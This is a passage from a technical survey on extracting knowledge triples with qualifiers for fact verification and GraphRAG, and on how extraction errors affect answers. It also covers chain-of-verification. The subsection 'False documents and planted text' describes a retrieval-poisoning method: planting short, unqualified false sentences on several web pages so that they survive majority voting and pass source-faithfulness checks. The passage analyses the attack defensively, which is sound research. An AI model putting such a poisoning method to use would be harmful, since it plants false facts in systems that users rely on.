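
They found that 12.68% of the facts, or about 57, were incomplete, meaning a reader needed other text to interpret them correctly. Earlier work had attributed some incomplete facts to ambiguous entities, such as a "he" or "the company" with nothing to show who is meant. Here ambiguous entities accounted for only 38%. Another 51% lacked a condition, and 6% lacked one side of a comparison, such as a fact that says a book has "more code examples" without naming the other book. Replacing every pronoun with a name would therefore leave more than half of these facts incomplete.

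If 51% of the incomplete facts lacked a condition, about 6.5% of all the facts did. The sample is small and comes from chatbot answers, not retrieved documents, so the rate could easily differ elsewhere. But these facts were sentences, which have room for an "if" clause. In the table's gold example, SAFE included the price drop but left out the condition about jewelry. Evidently, a format with room for conditions doesn't guarantee that the model will include them, and an extractor limited to three slots probably loses more.

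The annotators also found that SAFE had failed to extract some links between sentences, mostly causes, conditions and the order of events. On average, an answer had 1.24 of these missing facts and 24.5 extracted ones.

VERIFACT, the system from this study, adds a repair step. Three language models look for incomplete and missing facts, and the system treats a fact as suspect if any of the three flags it. Together, the models found 89% of the incomplete facts that annotators had marked and 85% of the missing ones. Individually, they agreed poorly with the annotators (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). VERIFACT is designed to allow false alarms because the next step only rewrites a suspect fact with more context, which can leave an already complete fact intact. The system extracted 19.2% fewer incomplete facts than the best competing method,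 and the repair step reduced missing facts by 37%.

### Whole sentences, linked triples and attached qualifiers

The most direct way to keep a qualifier is to store the original sentence. Khrouf and colleagues build on HyperGraphRAG, a system in which one link can connect any number of entities. They prompt the model to copy one to three consecutive sentences word for word and then list the entities in them. A program can then find the Airbus sentence by looking up the aircraft or either city, and the sentence still includes the year. The copy can omit a condition only if the condition is outside the copied sentences. Copying is safer than having a model rewrite each fact as a new sentence, as SAFE does.

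In their tests, a language model scored answers from 0 to 10 for completeness. Their system scored 7.94 on questions about novels and 5.80 on questions about merger agreements. HippoRAG 2, which builds its graph from ordinary triples, scored 6.19 and 4.12. The two systems also retrieve text differently, so the gap can't be attributed to the format alone.

Using whole sentences also has drawbacks. On the merger agreements, HippoRAG 2 recalled more of the relevant context (0.35 against 0.22). Khrouf and colleagues explain that contract clauses are worded so similarly that whole sentences are hard to tell apart, while short triples are more distinctive. Extracting triples was also roughly five to seven times cheaper and faster, which matters when a user is waiting for an answer.

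Another option is to spread the fact over several linked triples. RefChecker, a 2024 system for detecting hallucinations, does this with a longer version of the France sentence, in which the population excludes overseas departments:

- (France, has population of, 64.5 million)
- (France's population of 64.5 million, recorded in, 2026)
- (France's population of 64.5 million, excludes, overseas departments)

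The triples together contain all the information, but a retriever that selects only the top one gives the answering model an undated figure with no mention of the exclusion. One way to avoid this is to create a node for the event itself, with triples such as (flight 1, aircraft, Airbus A380) and (flight 1, from, Singapore). None of these triples is misleading alone, though the system has to collect all of them before it can describe the flight.

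The remaining option is to attach the qualifiers to the triple as extra labelled fields, as Wikidata does, so that they stay with it throughout the system. Extractors did something similar before large language models. OLLIE (2012) could mark a fact as somebody's belief or as dependent on an "if" clause, and MinIE (2017) labelled facts for attribution, polarity (affirmed or negated) and modality (certain or possible).

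The rest of the pipeline only has to keep the attached qualifiers. If the program that writes the final prompt prints only subject, relation and object, extracting the qualifiers was wasted effort.

### TriQua

TriQua uses attached qualifiers to check the factual accuracy of long texts written by language models. It splits a text into facts, searches for evidence on each one, and has a model decide if the evidence supports it. A simple fact is an ordinary triple. A complex fact has the form

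((subject, relation, object), {(q₁, v₁), …, (qₘ, vₘ)})

where each q is a qualifier's label, each v is its value, and m is the number of qualifiers. The text about France contains one fact of each kind. In the shorter bracket notation they look roughly like this:

(France, is located in, Europe)

(France, has population of, 64.5 million)[time: 2026, excluding: overseas departments]

Liu, Thoma and Rettinger give the model detailed rules about where each kind of information belongs. Hedges such as "may" stay in the relation. When the text reports what somebody said or found, the source becomes the subject and the claim becomes the object, so the movie example turns into (critics, described the movie as, thrilling). Conditions, dates, places and exceptions become qualifiers, and a comparison gets a "compared to" qualifier if the text makes clear what the other side of the comparison is.

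Negation also goes into the relation, and the prompt forbids writing a positive relation with the "not" in a qualifier. Otherwise, a program that ignores qualifiers would read the opposite of what the text means. For the Einstein sentence, (Einstein, did not win, Nobel Prize)[for: theory of relativity] obeys the rule, but its base triple is false without the qualifier, so (Einstein, did not win the Nobel Prize for, theory of relativity) is safer.

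A qualifier may modify only the base triple, not another qualifier. Suppose the Bank A rule required volatility to average below 2.0% over 30 days. The 30-day period modifies the condition, not the permission, so it has to go inside the condition's value, as in [condition: 30-day average volatility below 2.0%].

Complex facts were common. TriQua attached at least one qualifier to 44% of the facts it extracted from biographies and 39% of those from LongFact, a set of long answers on subjects such as business and virology. That is about double the share of Wikidata statements that have one, although TriQua counts as qualifiers some details that only add information, such as a note that Genoa is an Italian club. Two language models acting as judges put the rate of misused qualifiers between 1.1% and 2.2%, but agreed only moderately on which ones were misused.

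#### How TriQua scores a text

The base triple counts as one unit and each qualifier counts as one more, so a fact with m qualifiers has m + 1 units. The score is the share of units that the evidence supports, after removing duplicates:

TriQuaScore = supported units / total units

The France text has four units, one for the location and three for the population. If only the year were wrong, TriQua would give a score of 75%. RefChecker, with four triples, would also give 75%. VeriScore, a 2024 system that splits text into full sentences, would count one of two sentences as wrong and give 50%. Removing duplicates matters in cases like the Ronaldo sentence, where the club is attached to both titles and would otherwise count twice.

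A missing qualifier may not lower the score the way a wrong one does. If the extractor leaves out "excluding overseas departments", the population fact shrinks from three units to two, and the text still scores 100% as long as the verifier accepts what remains. Partial credit is also unsuitable for some uses. If the extractor recorded Bank A's volatility limit as 3.0% instead of 2.0%, the fact would score 50%, yet anyone who relied on it and let volatility reach 2.5% would break the rule.

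#### Results against RefChecker and VeriScore

Liu, Thoma and Rettinger compared the three systems on several tasks. These are the results with Qwen3.5-397B, the largest Qwen model they used:

| Measure | RefChecker | VeriScore | TriQua |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference from human scores, biographies (lower is better) | 0.0847 | 0.0895 | 0.0821 |
| Rank correlation with human scores, biographies | 0.879 | 0.858 | 0.873 |
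| Extracted facts that the source text supports, LongFact | 92.9% | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| Extracted facts that make sense alone, LongFact | 91.3% | 98.0% | 95.4% |
| F1 on short claims | 81.1 | 83.6 | 85.9 |

The biography test used 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. People had already judged what share of the facts in each was correct. TriQua's scores were closest to the human ones with all five models tested, though with most models its lead over RefChecker was well under one percentage point. With three of the five models, RefChecker was better at ranking the biographies by accuracy. For biographies, plain triples do nearly as well as triples with qualifiers. Much of a biography consists of birthplaces, jobs and awards, which fit into plain triples.

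On LongFact the gap is wider. The source text supported 98.5% of TriQua's facts and 92.9% of RefChecker's, and RefChecker extracted only about half as many (5,198 against 10,032). The same Qwen model extracted the facts and judged them, which might have biased the results, but a second judge from another developer ranked the three systems in the same order. VeriScore's sentences were the most likely to make sense alone, sometimes because the model had added context that the text did not contain. Asking a model for complete facts can therefore lead it to invent some.

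The short claims in the last row came with evidence attached. TriQua had the best overall F1 of the three systems, but VeriScore beat it on two of the four datasets. With a smaller Qwen model, RefChecker also scored slightly higher than TriQua on one dataset, a set of 89 scientific claims. Checking each claim whole worked better than any of the three systems, with an F1 of 86.2 for the larger model and 87.6 for the smaller one, compared with TriQua's 83.5 on the smaller model. When a system splits a claim, wrongly rejecting one piece is enough to reject the whole claim. If a pipeline already has a short claim and the passage it came from, splitting the claim before checking it may not help.

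### Extractors that store or check qualifiers

TriQua extracts facts to check a text. Other recent systems use the same kind of record to build a graph for answering questions. Chepurova, Bulatov and colleagues (2025), in *Wikontic*, have a language model write triples with Wikidata-style qualifiers, such as (Nolan, directed, Inception)[point in time: 2010]. They point out that a time, place or condition usually can't stand alone as a separate fact, so a system with nowhere to attach it will lose it.

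The MINE-1 benchmark measures how much of an article's information a graph retains. A language model judges whether the graph contains each fact on a list taken from the article. With GPT-4o as the extractor, Wikontic retained 84% of the facts, compared with 66% for KGGen and 48% for GraphRAG, two systems that build graphs without qualifiers like Wikontic's. Wikontic also corrects relations and merges duplicate names, so some of the difference probably comes from those steps.

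TRACE-KG, a system by Abolhasani and colleagues, gives every relation eight qualifier fields, for time, place, operating constraints, conditions, uncertainty, causes, logical markers and anything else. On 25 of the MINE-1 articles, the full system retained 91.4% of the 375 facts checked. Without qualifier extraction, it retained 82.4%. Removing any of the other three parts they tested caused a smaller drop.

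A named field for conditions may also make the model more likely to extract them. Usman's form-filling experiments suggest that this could backfire if the model had to fill in every field, but TRACE-KG allows empty ones. When two duplicate relations have conflicting qualifiers, the system keeps both. If one has a qualifier that the other lacks, the merged relation keeps it. That works well for two descriptions of the same fact, but it could also preserve a condition that a newer document has lifted.

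On the full benchmark, AutoSchemaKG retained even more than TRACE-KG (95.1% against 90.2%), partly because it copied long passages of the article into its entity names. Abolhasani and colleagues treat this as a flaw, since a graph is supposed to be compact. But it may be a reasonable way to keep the conditions in a graph that is built to answer one question and then discarded.

Loconte and colleagues check qualifiers against an ontology, in this case Wikidata's rules for what kinds of things each relation can connect and which qualifiers it can have. "Educated at" can have a date but not a color, so (Alan Turing, educated at, Princeton University)[point in time: 1938] passes. When a qualifier breaks a rule, a language model rereads the source text and either corrects the qualifier or leaves it unchanged. For example, the publication date of *Animal Farm* can't have the qualifier "location: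 London", so the model can change it to "place of publication: London". On text from HotpotQA, these corrections raised the share of valid qualifiers from 33.6% to 91.5% with a Qwen3 model and from 35.7% to 96.8% with GPT-OSS-120B.

Valid here means only well-formed, so a valid qualifier can still be wrong. For example, a date of 1838 for Turing's doctorate would have passed the check. The check also doesn't detect qualifiers that the extractor left out. With the Qwen3 model, the graph had 45,721 qualifiers both before and after the corrections. When the ontology's rules were added to the extraction prompt, 97.7% of GPT-OSS-120B's qualifiers were valid, but it produced only 8,639 of them, compared with about 45,000 without the rules. The percentage alone doesn't show that drop.

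To see if the qualifiers helped with answering questions, Loconte and colleagues deleted them from the finished graph. With GPT-OSS-120B, the F1 score of the answers fell from 56.8 to 48.1 on HotpotQA and from 29.9 to 23.4 on MuSiQue, another set of questions that require several facts. Deleting the qualifiers from Wikontic's graphs lowered its scores by about five points on each. These drops probably overstate the advantage of qualifiers over an ordinary triple extractor, which might have put some of the same details into the relation or the object. And if a question asks for a year, the qualifier may be the answer, so the drops include questions whose answer was deleted, along with any that the system got wrong because a condition was missing.

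## What extraction errors do to retrieval and answers

A faulty triple does harm only if the system uses it. Even then, the model may answer correctly, because it can often rely on the original passage or its own memory. The measured effect of extraction errors therefore varies considerably between experiments.

### How each error reaches the answer

In the earlier question about the tomb of the Mona Lisa's painter, the retriever might also find a passage comparing Leonardo with Michelangelo, whose tomb is in the church of Santa Croce in Florence. The extractor might then assign the tomb to the wrong man and produce the triple (da Vinci, buried in, Santa Croce). A system that extracts once and then answers may name the wrong church. A system that searches in several rounds can go further wrong, because it uses the triple to write its next query and retrieves passages about Santa Croce. Those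 passages are genuine and mention many tombs, so the mistake now looks better supported. Ma, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Worry About Quality*, call this "retrieval drift".

A missing triple breaks a chain of facts. In one example, a graph records that the A15 Bionic chip powers the iPhone 13 and that Apple has its head office in Cupertino, but it lacks the triple that joins them, (A15 Bionic, designed by, Apple Inc.). Answering where the designer of the phone's chip has its head office requires all three triples. A retriever that ranks triples will still rank something first. If the graph contains (A15 Bionic, manufactured by, TSMC), the retriever may return that triple instead, and the answer will be Hsinchu, Taiwan, rather than Cupertino.

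When the extractor loses a condition, the answer can be wrong even if retrieval works perfectly. The triple (Bank A, permitted in, Region X) leaves out the volatility limit but names the right bank and region, so a good retriever will rank it first, and the answer will omit the limit too.

Lost dates also cause errors when a system joins triples. Suppose Ms Lee ran Group B until 2015, and Group B bought Bank A in 2020. The undated triples (Ms Lee, chief executive of, Group B) and (Group B, owns, Bank A) were each true at some point, but together they wrongly suggest that Lee once controlled Bank A. Undated triples can also contradict each other, like the two populations for France. *MemGraphRAG* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a temporal conflict. GraphRAG pipelines usually extract from each passage separately and, as Zhuang and colleagues point out, have no step that reconciles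 the results.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose each triple is right with probability 0.9 and errors are independent. If a question needs three triples, the probability that all three are right is 0.9³, or about 73%. In general, if each triple is right with probability p, all n triples in a chain are right with probability pⁿ.

| Probability that one triple is right | Two triples | Three triples | Four triples |
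|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 64% | 51% | 41% |
| 0.90 | 81% | 73% | 66% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 86% | 81% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 97% | 96% |

Errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If the extractor misreads who "he" is, it may get every triple from that paragraph wrong. When errors cluster like this, fewer chains contain an error. With p = 0.9, the share of three-triple chains that are entirely correct ranges from 70%, if no chain contains more than one error, to 90%, if errors always occur together. The 73% calculated for independent errors is therefore near the low end of that range. But the calculation also assumes that the triples in a chain are as accurate as the rest, which may not hold because a retriever picks triples that resemble the question, and a false triple can resemble it closely.

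Errors do less damage when several passages state the same fact. If two passages state each fact and the extractor's errors on them are independent, it gets at least one right 99% of the time, and all three facts come through in 97% of cases. This works well for omissions, because one correct extraction is enough. When an error produces a false triple, the system must choose between two conflicting triples. With three passages per fact and a majority vote, each fact is right 97.2% of the time and the chain about 92%. But real passages often copy one another, and a model that makes an error on one sentence will probably make the same error on its copy. Extraction at query time also covers only a few passages, so many facts will appear just once.

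*Beyond Chunks and Graphs* (Gong, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 95.9% of triples from 50 documents were correct in a manual check. At that rate, rather than the assumed 0.9, a chain of three triples is wholly right about 88% of the time, provided all three were extracted. But extraction missed at least one key fact in 26 of the 50 documents, and only 16 had no errors.

Their system, T2RAG, turns a question into triples with blanks and fills the blanks over several rounds by searching a store of extracted triples. When asked who is the child of the performer of "Me and Bobby McGee", it first finds the performer, Roger Miller, and then his child, Dean Miller. (The question is ambiguous without a qualifier, because several singers recorded the song, most famously Janis Joplin.) On MuSiQue, T2RAG's answers exactly matched the reference for 48.5% of questions that needed two facts, 31.3%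 of those that needed three and 14.5% of those that needed four. If every step succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-fact score, the three-fact and four-fact scores would be 34% and 23%. HippoRAG 2 scored 43.8%, 27.2% and 22.3%, and the same calculation predicts 29% and 19% for the last two. The predictions roughly fit the scores, but steps can also fail in retrieval or reasoning, so extraction errors don't explain all of the decline.

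### The same questions with different triples

In *Dissecting GraphRAG*, Nishida, Munne and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of extraction quality by running the same questions through one pipeline with triples from three sources: human annotators, small models that the researchers fine-tuned on such annotations, and GPT-4o-mini prompted with three worked examples.

The study uses two datasets, each with 384 questions. CDR-QA covers 1,500 biomedical abstracts and one relation, chemicals inducing diseases. DocRED-QA covers 4,051 Wikipedia articles and many relations. Both datasets have three types of question. Some ask for everything linked to one entity, such as the chemicals that induce a certain heart defect. Some ask what two entities have in common. The rest need two steps, such as finding the chemicals that induce the same diseases as the drug clonazepam.

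The pipeline merges the triples into a graph, divides the graph into groups of linked entities and writes a report on each group. For each question, it retrieves ten short excerpts from the reports, and GPT-4o answers from them. The score is answer recall, the share of correct entities that the answer names. The default setup uses fairly large groups, and GPT-4o-mini writes the reports. In the best setup, each group is an entity with its immediate neighbours, and a program lists the triples using a template.

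| Dataset | Source of triples | Relation precision | Relation recall | Answer recall, default setup | Answer recall, best setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDR-QA | People | 100% | 100% | 11.7% | 56.7% |
| CDR-QA | Fine-tuned small models | 66.0% | 70.2% | 7.7% | – |
| CDR-QA | GPT-4o-mini | 38.2% | 90.2% | 4.8% | 28.0% |
| DocRED-QA | People | 100% | 100% | 18.3% | 26.7% |
| DocRED-QA | Fine-tuned small models | 66.5% | 58.9% | 18.2% | – |
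| DocRED-QA | GPT-4o-mini | 10.8% | 18.7% | 14.5% | 21.1% |

With the best setup, replacing the manual triples with GPT-4o-mini's halved answer recall on CDR-QA and lowered it by about a fifth on DocRED-QA.

The CDR-QA results suggest that false relations can make answers worse even when the true ones are also extracted. GPT-4o-mini extracted more of the true chemical–disease relations than the fine-tuned models did, but about 62% of the relations it extracted were false, and its triples led to worse answers. The answering model receives only ten excerpts, so false triples probably crowded out true ones.

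On DocRED-QA, extraction quality mattered much less. Answer recall was almost the same with the fine-tuned models' triples as with manual ones, even though a third of the models' relations were wrong. With GPT-4o-mini's triples, the share of needed triples that the pipeline retrieved in the default setup fell from 45.1% to 5.6%, but answer recall fell by less than four points. GPT-4o may well have known many of the answers already, since they come from Wikipedia, but it wouldn't know what is in a company's private files. Another possible reason is that GPT-4o-mini was free to invent relation names, so a useful triple could fail to match the reference.

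The steps after extraction mattered about as much as extraction itself. On CDR-QA, going back to the larger groups reduced answer recall from 56.7% to 24.4%, a slightly bigger drop than from switching to GPT-4o-mini's triples. Having GPT-4o-mini write the reports reduced it to 33.5%, because the reports often omitted facts that were in the graph or added irrelevant ones. GPT-4o-mini's triples in the best setup gave more than twice the answer recall of manual triples in the default setup.

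The study has some limits as evidence about hallucinated relations:

- GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and current models are much stronger. Even among older models the choice made a difference. With the smaller groups and model-written reports, using Llama 3.1 70B for both extraction and reports raised answer recall on CDR-QA from 16.9% to 21.1%.
- Answer recall has no penalty for wrong entities. If a false triple adds a disease that the chemical does not cause, the score stays the same. Nishida and colleagues chose the metric because the annotations are incomplete and an extra answer may be correct, but it probably understates the harm from false relations.
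- GPT-4o-mini also made more mistakes in finding the entities. Only 60.6% of the chemicals and diseases it marked in the CDR texts were right, against 87.7% for the fine-tuned models. Some of the lost recall must come from those mistakes.
- The researchers generated the questions from the manual triples, which favours those triples. A true fact that the annotators missed could never be the answer.

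Apart from extraction errors, the scores are also low because two-step questions in DocRED-QA have 66 correct answers on average, and one has 2,264, far more than an answer of normal length can list.

### Weak extractors

Ma and colleagues also compared five extraction models, giving each the same prompt. They first examined the triples for 600 questions by hand. All five models made the same kinds of error, in different proportions: vague relations, relations between the wrong entities, reversed meanings, missing links and dropped qualifiers. They then tested several GraphRAG systems on the resulting graphs. This table shows the share of HotpotQA answers that exactly matched the reference.

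| Extractor | HippoRAG 2 | NeuroPath | CS-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 12.9% | 21.7% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 31.2% | 37.2% | 52.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.8% | 46.8% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.7% | 51.5% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 52.3% | 52.2% | 54.8% |

HippoRAG 2 scores four times as high with the strongest extractor as with the weakest. Most of that gain comes from replacing very small models, and scores with the top two extractors are within two points of each other. A team that already uses a strong model is therefore unlikely to see a similar gain from a slightly better one. The effect also depends on the questions: on 2WikiMultihopQA, a benchmark whose chains of facts are more regular, HippoRAG 2 scored 38.6% with the weakest extractor and 51.5% with the best.

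CS-RAG is the system that Ma and colleagues designed to tolerate bad graphs, and its score barely moves. It works in four steps.

1. A language model splits the question into small patterns, each with a blank and several wordings of the relation. For example, one pattern might look for an award that *Apollo 13* was "nominated for" or "up for".
2. The system finds triples that match the pattern and gives each a score.
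3. It checks whether the scores clearly favour a few candidates.
4. If they do, it carries those candidates forward to the next pattern. Otherwise it looks for passages about that step and does not build further on the triples.

For step 3, the system converts the scores into probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, which add up to 1, and calculates an effective number of candidates:

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

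N is 1 when one candidate has all the probability and 4 when four candidates are equally likely. The check passes when N is at or below a threshold, which was 2.0 for HotpotQA. At that threshold, the top candidate must have a probability of at least 1/2, because the sum of the squared probabilities can't exceed the largest probability. This rules out guessing among many similar options, but a single false triple that fits the pattern well would pass easily, as would a triple that has lost its condition.

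CS-RAG's scores stay stable because it mostly answers from passages when the graph is bad. On HotpotQA, 61.5% of steps passed the check when GPT-4o-mini had built the graph, but only 15.6% did when the smallest Qwen model had. On MuSiQue, moving from the strictest threshold tested to the loosest raised the share of steps that relied on triples from about a quarter to 81% and lowered F1 from 47.9 to 35.2. Using more triples also cut the time per question from 8.8 seconds to 3.3.

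Ma and colleagues also deliberately damaged a graph, altering each triple with a probability between 10% and 50%. In some runs they made relations vague, swapped entities or reversed meanings. In others they deleted triples or removed qualifiers such as dates. The competing systems got worse as the damage increased, especially when it was close to the entities in the question, while CS-RAG's performance stayed nearly level. The runs that removed qualifiers also deleted triples, so the results don't isolate the harm done by lost qualifiers.

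### When errors barely matter

Other experiments found that a graph can contain many bad triples without much effect on the answers. In the MemGraphRAG study, Wu and colleagues grouped triples by pattern, such as person–born in–country, and removed the 40% of triples with the rarest patterns. Accuracy on medical questions rose slightly, from 64.85% to 65.28%.

The result shows that the system could do without the removed triples, but not that they were false or that 40% of any graph is expendable. Rare patterns are often asides unconnected to the main subject, so few questions depend on them. Removing 40% at random would also break chains that the questions need. Wu and colleagues do have evidence that irrelevant triples are a burden. On a medical dataset, the graph-based system GFM-RAG retrieved more of the needed evidence than ordinary RAG (84.3% against 71.8%), but much less of what it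 retrieved was relevant (38.5% against 62.9%). The graph-based systems they compared also gave less accurate answers.

Guo, Shomer and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering GraphRAG with Knowledge Filtering and Integration*, did the opposite by adding noise. They had a GPT model write 30 irrelevant or incorrect paths (sequences of linked triples) and put them in the prompt with the retrieved ones. F1 fell slightly, from 54.95 to 53.72 on CWQ, whose questions need up to four steps, and from 70.75 to 68.81 on the simpler WebQSP. They also tested a filter that removed the paths that received the least attention from the model, then had a language model rank the rest. It raised F1 to 55.67 on CWQ and 73.01 on WebQSP, higher than before the noise was added.

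The prompt still contained the correct paths alongside the noise. The model's attention scores were higher on average for paths that contained the right answer, which may explain why it could mostly ignore the others. An extraction error usually alters or omits the triple that the system needs, as in the damaged graphs of Ma and colleagues, so the model has no correct version to use. The paths also came from Freebase, a curated database, and the answering model was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned for this task, so the result may not apply to noisy extracted graphs or current models. Even with a curated graph, Guo and colleagues found that retrieval made the answer worse for 16.9% of questions, compared with the same model answering from memory.

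T2RAG offers the best case for triples. Gong and colleagues examined 3,000 benchmark questions and found that the extracted triples covered 99% of them at least partly. But answering a multi-step question requires every fact in the chain, and the triples fully covered about 72% of questions on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA and only 23% on MuSiQue. T2RAG makes up for some of the gaps by also giving the model the passages the triples came from. Without the passages, exact matches fell from 66.0% to 62.0% on 2WikiMultihopQA and from 33.0% to 21.6% on MuSiQue.

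The triples were still very useful for finding the right passages. When Gong and colleagues kept the rest of the method but searched whole passages instead of triples, F1 on 2WikiMultihopQA dropped from 66.1 to 23.0. A short triple matches a short query better than a long passage does. Even a triple that lacks a condition can be used this way, provided the model then reads the passage it came from.

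Extraction isn't always the weakest part of the system. Gong and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify 775 wrong answers from T2RAG on MuSiQue. In 46% of them, T2RAG had retrieved the right information but the model filled in a blank incorrectly. Missing information accounted for 31%, and the search rather than the extractor must have caused some of those errors.

### What entity answers can hide

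The expected answer in most of these benchmarks is a name. Gong and colleagues restricted answers to exactly one entity or a yes or no, and Nishida and colleagues counted an entity as correct if any of its known names appeared in the answer. Under such scoring, a system can lose a condition and still get full marks. If the question is where Bank A may execute high-leverage trades, "Region X" is marked correct whether or not the system retained the volatility limit.

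Entity questions can reveal some lost qualifiers. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, "2010 Academy Award for Best Director" becomes "Academy Award for Best Director". A system asked who won the award in 2010 needs the year to pick Kathryn Bigelow from the other winners, so losing the year can produce a wrong name. This probably explains part of the drop in F1 that Loconte and colleagues measured after deleting qualifiers from their graph. Their test didn't cover conditions that limit an answer the system has already found.

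None of the experiments described here measures the loss of such conditions. A suitable test question would be whether Bank A may trade on a day with 3% volatility, because the right answer changes if the condition is missing. Until someone tests systems on many such questions, a high benchmark score is weak evidence that a system keeps conditions. For medical, legal or compliance questions, it is hardly evidence at all, because the condition is often what the user needs to know.

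### False documents and planted text

The errors described so far came from extractors misreading correct source text. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues, 2026) tested the reverse, where the source text is wrong. GPT-4o-mini built a graph at query time from five documents retrieved for each question. When the answer required combining several documents and none of them was noise, the graph usually helped. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 82% from plain text and between 80% and 88% from the graph, depending on the prompt. The older GPT-3.5 improved from 55% to between 82% and 87%.

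The graph did much worse when the documents contained false facts. GPT-4o-mini answered 96% of these questions correctly with no documents and 71% with the false documents as plain text. With a graph built from the same documents and nearly the same prompt, it answered 11% correctly. Other prompts gave between 0% and 35%, though the prompt that gave 0% told the model to rely on the documents, so the model was arguably following instructions. The graph may do worse because it removes the surrounding text that can make a false claim look doubtful. The pattern was less clear for GPT-3.5, which scored 9% from plain text and between 1% and 24% from the graph.

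An attacker could also plant false text, for example by publishing a web page that names the wrong tomb for Leonardo. They could write short, unqualified sentences that are easy to turn into triples, and repeat them on several pages to defeat a majority vote. Amamou and colleagues used false documents from a benchmark, so their figures show how far false sources can lower accuracy but don't measure a deliberate attack. The planted page must be among the few that the retriever returns at query time. If it is, a triple extracted from it will be faithful to its source, so a verifier that only compares triples with their source text will accept it.

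## Chain-of-verification: the original procedure and its results

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) introduced chain-of-verification (CoVe) to help a model catch false statements in answers it had written from memory, without a source text. The model can compare its draft only with whatever else it remembers, so CoVe checks for truth rather than faithfulness to a source.

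### The four steps

The paper's main example is a request to name some politicians born in New York. One model performs every step, with a different prompt for each.

1. The model drafts an answer as usual. ChatGPT's list began with Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.
2. The model reads the request and the draft, and writes questions that test the draft's claims, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
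3. The model answers the questions. Clinton was born in Chicago, Trump in Queens and Bloomberg in Boston.
4. The model reads the draft together with the questions and answers, and writes a revised version. Clinton and Bloomberg are gone, Trump is still there, and the list continues with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

The model generates the questions without a template. If a draft says that the Mexican-American War lasted from 1846 to 1848, one question might be "When did the Mexican-American War start and end?" In the biography tests, the prompt for step 4 introduces the answers with "From another source", although they come from the same model. Presumably this makes the model give more weight to any disagreement between the answers and the draft.

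### Why the draft has to be hidden

A language model chooses each word in light of everything in its prompt, so a false statement there makes the same false statement more likely to come out again. If the model can see a draft that lists Clinton among the New Yorkers while it answers the question about her birthplace, it may well answer "New York". The check then confirms the error it was supposed to find. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared four ways of running step 3:

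- In the joint version, the model writes the questions and the answers in one go, with the draft in view.
- In the two-step version, it writes the questions with the draft in view, then answers them all in a second prompt that contains only the questions.
- In the factored version, every question gets its own prompt, so the answers can't influence one another either. The prompts can run in parallel.
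- The factor-and-revise version adds a comparison before the final rewrite. For each question, a separate prompt shows the model the original claim and the new answer, and the model labels the claim consistent, partially consistent or inconsistent.

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) adapts CoVe to mathematics as a baseline and uses the factored version for the same reason. A model that can't see its earlier solution is more likely to catch a mistake in it than to rationalize it.

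The comparison step can also go wrong, as the paper's own example inadvertently shows. The draft mentions the United States' annexation of Texas in 1845. The verification question is when Texas seceded from Mexico, and the answer is 1836. The paper treats this as an inconsistency that the model should detect, but both dates are correct. The question tested the date of secession instead of the date of annexation, so a strict comparison would reject a true statement.

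### Results on lists

The experiments used Llama 65B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, so each prompt included a few worked examples. The baseline was the same model's unchecked draft.

The first test had 56 questions of the form "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", each with a different combination of profession and city. The correct answers came from Wikidata, typically about 600 names per question. The model listed only a handful, so the main measure was precision.

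| Version | Precision | Correct names per question | Wrong names per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.17 | 0.59 | 2.95 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.79 |

The two-step version more than doubled precision, mostly by making the lists shorter. The average list shrank from about three and a half names to one. The number of wrong names fell by 77%, but the number of correct ones also fell by 36%. Dhuliawala and colleagues call that a relatively small reduction, but in the terms used for triples, at least a third of the correct names were false rejections. A user who wants a few examples of New York politicians loses little, but a system that needs one particular fact to complete a chain could lose the answer.

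In the table, both versions that hide the draft beat the joint one, but asking each question in its own prompt (factored) did slightly worse than asking them all together (two-step). On a second, harder set of 55 questions taken from Wikipedia categories, such as endemic orchids of Vietnam, factored did slightly better than two-step (0.22 against 0.21), while joint scored 0.15 and the draft 0.12. Most of the benefit seems to come from hiding the draft. With about 55 questions in each set, the difference between the two-step and factored versions could easily be chance.

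### Results on short answers and biographies

MultiSpanQA is a set of questions with several separate answers, for example who invented the first printing press and in what year. The researchers used 418 of them and withheld the documents that normally come with the questions. F1 rose from 0.39 to 0.46 with the joint version and 0.48 with the factored one. With the factored version, precision rose from 0.40 to 0.50 and recall from 0.38 to 0.46, so CoVe doesn't always lose correct answers when it reduces wrong ones. When a question asks for a year, the verification step can supply the right one, which the revision can then use to replace the wrong one.

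In the last test, the model wrote short biographies. An automatic judge with access to retrieved text then estimated the percentage of correct facts in each, a measure called FActScore. The last two columns of this table are approximate because they multiply that percentage by the average number of facts.

| Version | FActScore | Facts per biography | Correct facts | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
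| Draft only | 55.9 | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor-and-revise | 71.4 | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

The explicit comparison made the largest difference. It removed more wrong facts and kept more correct ones than plain factored checking did. Compared with the draft, it halved the number of wrong facts but also removed about 0.5 correct facts per biography. The "partially consistent" label may have helped, since it lets the model keep the correct part of a claim instead of discarding all of it.

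These scores put Llama 65B ahead of the 2023 versions of ChatGPT (58.7) and the search-based PerplexityAI (61.6). PerplexityAI was still better on very rare facts, where a model has memorized little and retrieval is the only reliable method.

### Why a model can correct itself at all

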